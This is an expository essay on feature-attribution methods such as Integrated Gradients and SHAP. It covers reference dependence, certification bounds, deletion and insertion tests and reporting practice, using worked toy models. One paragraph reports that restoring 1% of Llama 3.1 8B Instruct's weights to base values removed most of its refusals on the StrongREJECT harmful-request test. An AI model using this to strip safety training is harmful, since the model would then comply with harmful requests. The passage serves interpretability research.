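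*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two forecasting models on data where the second value of each series, x2, is always δ times the first, x1. One model forecasts β·x2 and the other forecasts β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1), so their forecasts are identical on this data. In the experiment, the average size of the gradient for x1 was 0 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a common program for computing SHAP values, both gave 0 and 0.20. The paper counts the non-zero values as errors because it requires models that agree on the data to receive the same attributions.

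Whether they are errors depends on the question. If someone changes x1 alone, the input no longer fits the pattern in the data, and the two models respond differently. The paper's criterion requires a score of zero for any feature that adds no information about the forecast once the others are known. In these data, each feature determines the other, so both features would have to score zero even though the forecast varies. The predictions on the data do determine the slope along the pattern. Raising x1 by 1 and x2 by δ changes both models' forecasts by β·δ.

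### Evaluating the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model at many inputs near x. For spurious features, they assume that the output changes by at most K per unit of a feature. To test whether the output changes by ε or more within an interval of length δ, they evaluate the model at n random points. They give the test's sensitivity as 1 − (1 − 2ε/(K·δ))ⁿ.

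This formula is too optimistic. It assumes that a peak of height ε is visible over a stretch of length 2ε/K, but if the peak is at the end of the interval, half of that stretch lies outside it, so the worst-case formula should use ε instead of 2ε.

The correction matters most when several features vary together. For ten features, K = 1, a 5% change in the features and a 1% change in output, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of over 90%. If the peak is in a corner of the range, random points need about 22 million evaluations. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature, or 59,049 evaluations in total, works better because it detects every such change. Three evaluations are enough for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that no search can avoid this growth in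 the worst case.

### Does a method outside the theorem offer a guarantee?

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a task. Its method scores the internal components of a language model, such as attention heads, by comparing two inputs. Each component has a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1, the component keeps what it computes in the current run. At 0, it takes its value from the second input, and in between it mixes the two. Each training step draws a random budget k, turns the scores into mask values that add up to k, runs the model, and adjusts the scores to preserve the output for the first input as well as possible. The final scores rank the components by how important it is to keep them.

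Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their scores, which are neither complete nor linear. The scores are not complete because adding a constant to all of them changes no mask, so their sum cannot represent a difference in output. For linearity, consider a model with only one component. The mask value equals the budget whatever the score is, so training leaves the score at its initial value of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues' definition of linearity would then require zero scores in every additive model. The method is still related to Integrated Gradients. After one step of plain gradient descent, its expected scores approximately equal a multiple of Integrated Gradients scores, weighted toward the middle of the path and with their average subtracted.

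Falling outside the theorem is not a guarantee, since randomly drawn scores are also neither complete nor linear. A counterexample of the same kind applies to this method. With N components, the budget is at most N − 1, so training never uses a mask whose values add up to more than N − 1. This rules out every mask that partly replaces one component and keeps the others whole. Two models that differ only at such masks receive the same scores given the same random draws, even if partly replacing a component improves the output in one model and worsens it in the other.

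The evidence for the method comes from direct measurements of the task. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well the top-ranked components preserve a model's behaviour, it scored 5.6 on a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also ranked the weight changes that had turned a base model into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When they restored 1% of the weights to their base values, the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Restoring those weights was therefore enough to remove most refusals on the prompts tested, though other sets of weights might do the same. This conclusion comes from changing the model, not from a property of the scores used to rank the weight changes.

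### Sums, differences and orders

By completeness, the sum of the scores certifies F(x) − F(r), which an analyst can also compute by evaluating the model twice. The sum does not constrain the individual scores. If x and r differ in every feature, any list of scores s_i that sums to F(x) − F(r) is the attribution for the linear model with slopes s_i/(x_i − r_i).

Computed Integrated Gradients scores may not add up even to this total. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied the method to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that routes each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. When the model recomputed its routing along the path, the sum of the scores differed greatly from the difference in output. Fixing the routing substantially reduced this gap, probably because a change in routing can make the output jump, and an integral of slopes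 does not include jumps. However, the scores then describe a modified model whose routing stays fixed along the path.

For a feature that interacts with no other, a shared-reference difference certifies more. It equals the change in output when that feature switches from y_i to x_i, whatever values the other features have. It does not describe the output between those two values. In the energy model, the difference between 25 and 15 degrees is zero, although energy use falls to zero at 20 degrees.

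If the feature may interact with others, a single difference certifies little, but two unequal differences certify that it does interact. In the parcel model, the difference is 2.5 for reference (0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1), so the feature interacts. Equal differences do not rule out interaction, since references (0, 2) and (1, 0) both give 3.5 in the same model.

A stable order of the features certifies that one feature's score exceeds another's for the stated references, but not what happens when a feature changes. For every reference with r1 between 0 and 0.4 and r2 between 0 and 3, the number of parcels outranks the postage in both couriers' models, yet adding a third parcel raises the bill by 5 in one model and lowers it by 1 in the other.

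Ranking inputs by a feature's Baseline Shapley score can show that the model's output sometimes falls as that feature increases. Suppose two inputs differ only in feature i, and the input with the larger value of i has the lower score for i. Then raising i from the smaller value to the larger must lower the output for at least one setting of the other features, where each takes its value from either the inputs or the reference.

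The table covers the main quantities. "Either method" means Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley.

| Quantity | Assumptions | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero score for one reference | Either method | The model uses the feature somewhere between r and x | The direction of the feature's effect at x |
| Divided score for one reference | Integrated Gradients; the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance | The slope at x, to within L·‖x − r‖/2 | The sign of the slope, if that range includes zero |
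| Zero score for every reference in a region | Integrated Gradients with continuous derivatives on a convex region, or Baseline Shapley on a box | The model ignores the feature in that region | Anything outside the region |
| Sum of the scores | Completeness | F(x) − F(r) | How much each feature contributes |
| Shared-reference difference | Either method; the feature interacts with no other | The effect of switching the feature from y_i to x_i | The effect of values in between |
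| Two shared-reference differences that disagree | Either method | The feature interacts with another | Which feature it interacts with |
| Order of the features | A stated range of references | The order of the scores in that range | The effect of changing a feature |
| Non-zero partial derivative | The model is differentiable at x | The direction of the output for small enough steps | How small the steps must be |
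| Non-zero partial derivative with a bound | The slope changes by at most L per unit of the feature | The direction for steps shorter than 2·\|∂F/∂x_i(x)\|/L | The direction for longer steps |

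## How can an analyst test whether a finding depends on the reference?

Few findings about a trained model hold for every reference, but an analyst can measure how much a particular finding depends on the reference. The procedure below and its results for the parcel model follow from the definitions and do not come from a publication.

The analyst first writes the finding as a claim that a calculation could refute. "Parcels drove up the bill" is too vague, because it could mean that the number of parcels has a particular score, has a positive score, outranks the postage, or scores higher this month than in another month.

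Next, the analyst specifies the admissible references, meaning all those that would suit the question, and explains the choice before computing any scores. Higgs and colleagues note that the right reference depends on what the explanation is meant to reveal, and the same is true of a set of references. Suppose the firm asks why this month's bill is higher than in its quiet months, when it sent at most one parcel and the postage was between 1 and 4 dollars. Every reference with r1 between 0 and 1 and r2 between 1 and 4 is then admissible. If a field has competing conventions, the set should include them all. For images, Sarpong and Commey call the zero reference almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image, but many studies still use a black image.

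The analyst then computes each claim over the whole set and reports the range and any reversal. For x = (2, 3), Integrated Gradients gives:

| Claim | Range over the quiet months | Does it hold throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| The number of parcels scores 7 | Score of 4 to 11 | No |
| The number of parcels has a positive score | Score of 4 to 11 | Yes |
| The postage has a positive score | Score of −1.5 to 3 | No, it is negative when r2 exceeds 3 |
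| The number of parcels outranks the postage | Lead of 1 to 12 | Yes |
| The number of parcels scores higher than in the month (1, 5) | Difference of 3 to 5.5 | Yes |

The order depends on which months count as quiet. If a month with two parcels also counts, the reference (2, 1) gives the number of parcels a score of 0 and the postage a score of 4, so the postage ranks first.

A score can also change because of the software. When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features. The next steps are to compare their references and how they treat absent features, and then to measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. An analyst testing a reference needs to make the same checks while holding everything except the reference fixed.

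### From a list of references to a whole range

Software can test only a finite list of references, and agreement across that list supports the claim only for the references on it. Suppose a second courier charges the same as the first for up to two parcels but 6 less for three. Adding −x1·(x1 − 1)·(x1 − 2) to the parcel model gives these prices. Both models give the same scores for every reference with no parcels or one parcel. But for the reference (3, 0), the number of parcels scores −3.5 in the original model and 2.5 in the new one. For any finite list of references, adding a similar polynomial leaves the scores for that list unchanged but changes them for some other reference.

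The form of the model can extend the result to references the analyst has not tested. For example, Conditional Nonnegativity implies that the score for the number of parcels is non-negative for every reference with r1 up to 2 and a non-negative postage, so the analyst does not need to test a list of references. The ranges in the table are also exact, although they come from only four references. In a multilinear model, each score is linear in any one reference value when the others stay fixed, so its extremes over a box of references occur at the corners. With n features there are 2ⁿ corners, which is too many to check when the input is an image.

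A smoothness bound can also fill the gaps between tested references. Suppose the slope of F for feature i is at most B in absolute value and changes by at most M per unit of distance, and every admissible r_i is within D of x_i. Moving the reference a distance h within a convex set then changes the Integrated Gradients score of feature i by at most

(B + D·M/2) · h

where B and M must hold along all the lines from the references to x. For the number of parcels, B is 6, D is 2 and M is 1, so the limit is 7h. A grid of 21 references, spaced 0.5 apart, puts every quiet month within about 0.35 of a tested one. The lowest score on the grid is 4, so the score stays above 1.5 everywhere.

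Testing a finding with a small margin takes many more references. The same bound limits the change in the lead over the postage to 10h. The smallest lead is 1, so h must be below 0.1. A square grid with a spacing of 0.125 achieves this with 225 references.

For Baseline Shapley, a bound on the slopes of F is enough. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, each score changes by at most 2·L·h, because a score is an average of differences between two outputs, and each output changes by at most L·h. The bound applies to ReLU networks despite their kinks.

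### Comparing two inputs and changing one

For a comparison of two inputs, the analyst should also compute each feature's triangle curl, which is the direct comparison minus the shared-reference difference. For the months (2, 3) and (1, 5), the curl for the number of parcels ranges from 0.5 to 3 over the quiet months. The firm should therefore report the direct score of 6 separately from the shared-reference range of 3 to 5.5. The curls of all the features should sum to zero, so any remainder is numerical error.

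If the claim is about what would happen after a change, the analyst should make the change and run the model again. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have stated that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. If that were true of the parcel model, adding a third parcel would raise the prediction by 7 with reference (0, 0) and by 4 with reference (1, 1). When the model is run with a third parcel, the prediction rises by 5.

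Even a score computed against the intended new value can be wrong. With reference (1, 1), postage gets a score of 3, but cutting this month's postage to 1 lowers the bill from 10 to 6, a saving of 4. The two differ because the score averages over paths on which the number of parcels also changes. Evaluating the model directly at the new value, which Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend, needs no reference. It shows how the model responds, which may differ from what would happen in the world.

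### Deletion and insertion tests use their own reference

Researchers often use deletion and insertion tests to choose between attribution methods. A deletion test replaces an input's features with fill values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and sums the model's outputs after each step. A low total is good because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts from the fill values and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a high total is good. In both tests, the fill values act as a reference.

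For a linear model, the best order in either test is the order of b_i·(x_i − r_i), where r_i is the fill value. Those are exactly the attribution scores for that reference. Take F = x1 + x2 at (3, 2), for which the reference (0, 0) puts feature 1 first and (2, 0) puts feature 2 first. The deletion totals are:

| Fill values | Feature 1 replaced first | Feature 2 replaced first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
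| (2, 0) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Each ranking wins the test that uses its own reference, so the test cannot show which reference is better.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied this dependence in image classifiers using 11 kinds of fill, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. Their main experiment covered 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and they repeated it with nine fills and 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. On both networks, the ranking of attribution methods by deletion changed greatly with the fill.

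The ranking by insertion was more stable, especially on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues do not consider it more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. An attribution method can therefore score well by quickly making an unusual image resemble the training data. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from images close to the training data. Earlier work proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this still gave unstable rankings over 10 fills and 12 methods.

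They also prove that the best method for a linear model depends on the fill. They correctly show that with zeros, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference give the best order. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature makes the plain gradient's order the worst on average, not the best as they claim, because the noise raises the output most for the features with the largest slopes. For x1 + 2·x2 at (3, 1), the expected deletion total is 12 when x1 goes first and 12.5 when x2, the feature with the steeper slope, goes first. The error does not affect their broader conclusion, since the best order still changes with the fill.

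They propose making one fill image for each network and using it for every photograph. An optimiser keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the data set's average and adjusts only the phases, until the input to the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible. They reject fills that a generative model paints to match each photograph, because these can restore the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the deleted snow with more snow.

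The new fill balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than the other fills did. That does not show that it ranks attribution methods correctly. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Any fixed fill also still favours scores computed against that same fill when the model is linear.

Benchmarks with known answers can have the same problem. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models and their correct scores, but computes those scores against a reference, which is zero by default. If the parcel model were in such a benchmark, its correct scores with the default reference would be 7 and 3. A program that correctly computed 4 and 3 for the reference (1, 1) would appear to be wrong.

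### Similar quality scores, different explanations

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested their method with twelve references on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101. At each step from the reference to the image, the method divides the change in output among the pixels. The weights are a softmax of the squared partial derivatives divided by a constant. They sum to 1, so the scores are complete. But every weight is positive, so even a pixel that the model never uses generally gets a non-zero score.

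The results below are for five of the references. "Overlap" measures how closely the highlighted pixels match the object's outline, and higher values are better in every column.

| Reference | EVA-02, insertion | EVA-02, overlap | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| All ones | 0.587 | 0.121 | 0.492 | 0.157 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
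| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Pixels shuffled within windows | 0.549 | 0.027 | 0.425 | 0.137 |

The constant references, which also included a random colour and the average and median colours, gave similar results on these measures. The effects of noise and shuffling depended on the network. Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 but barely changed it on ResNet101. The constant references did not agree on everything, however, since on ResNet101 a random colour made the scores about a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the image than the zero reference did.

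Myana and colleagues conclude that constant references closely reproduce the behaviour of the default. Their tables support this for most quality measures but do not compare the explanations with each other. As they explain, insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so these scores cannot detect every difference between explanations. In the parcel model, the reference (0, 0) gives scores of 7 and 3, and the reference (0, 5) gives 12 and −2. The order is the same, so any test based on order alone rates the two explanations equally, although the postage score changes sign. Averages over many images can also hide changes in individual maps. To test agreement, an analyst needs to compare the maps for the same image directly, for example by counting the pixels whose scores change sign.

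Myana and colleagues also argue that their comparisons with other methods hold because every method used the same reference. But they varied the reference only for their own method, and other results show that the ranking of methods can change with the reference even when they all share it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports the range of each method's quality score over three references, but the ranges don't show that the ranking changes twice. The paper's method scores higher than GIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, with the zero image (0.345 to 0.254), but lower with the average colour (0.325 to 0.332). With the blurred image, Integrated Gradients overtakes GIG (0.304 to 0.288).

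### What the reporting checklist covers

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attribution. Authors should state:

1. the model and the output they explain
2. what counts as a feature, and how they processed the scores for display
3. the reference, or the reference distribution and the number of samples
4. how they represent absent features
5. the path or sampling strategy
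6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. whether the scores change when they randomise the model's weights or the training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failure modes that may apply

These items would let another researcher reproduce the scores, but none requires results for any other reference. The stability measures in item 9 mostly measure how the scores respond to small changes in the explained input, not the reference. The checklist does not require authors to name the fill values in an insertion or deletion test, although Sarpong and Commey warn elsewhere that both tests depend on them. In one of their two model answers, they report an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the fill values. In the other, they use 1,000 references from the training data and say there is no sampling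 error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 references, but another 1,000 could give different scores.

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a reference is a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present the scores as canonical. That standard is fair for a score, which is relative to one reference, but too weak for a general conclusion, such as that one feature mattered more than another. Readers who know the reference still cannot tell whether the conclusion would hold under a different reasonable choice. An eleventh item could require researchers to report the admissible references, why they were chosen, the range of the result and any reversals. For the parcel model, the entry might read: "Compared with months of at most one parcel and a postage of 1 to 4 dollars, the number of parcels outranks the postage by 1 to 12. The order reverses if months with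 two parcels are included."
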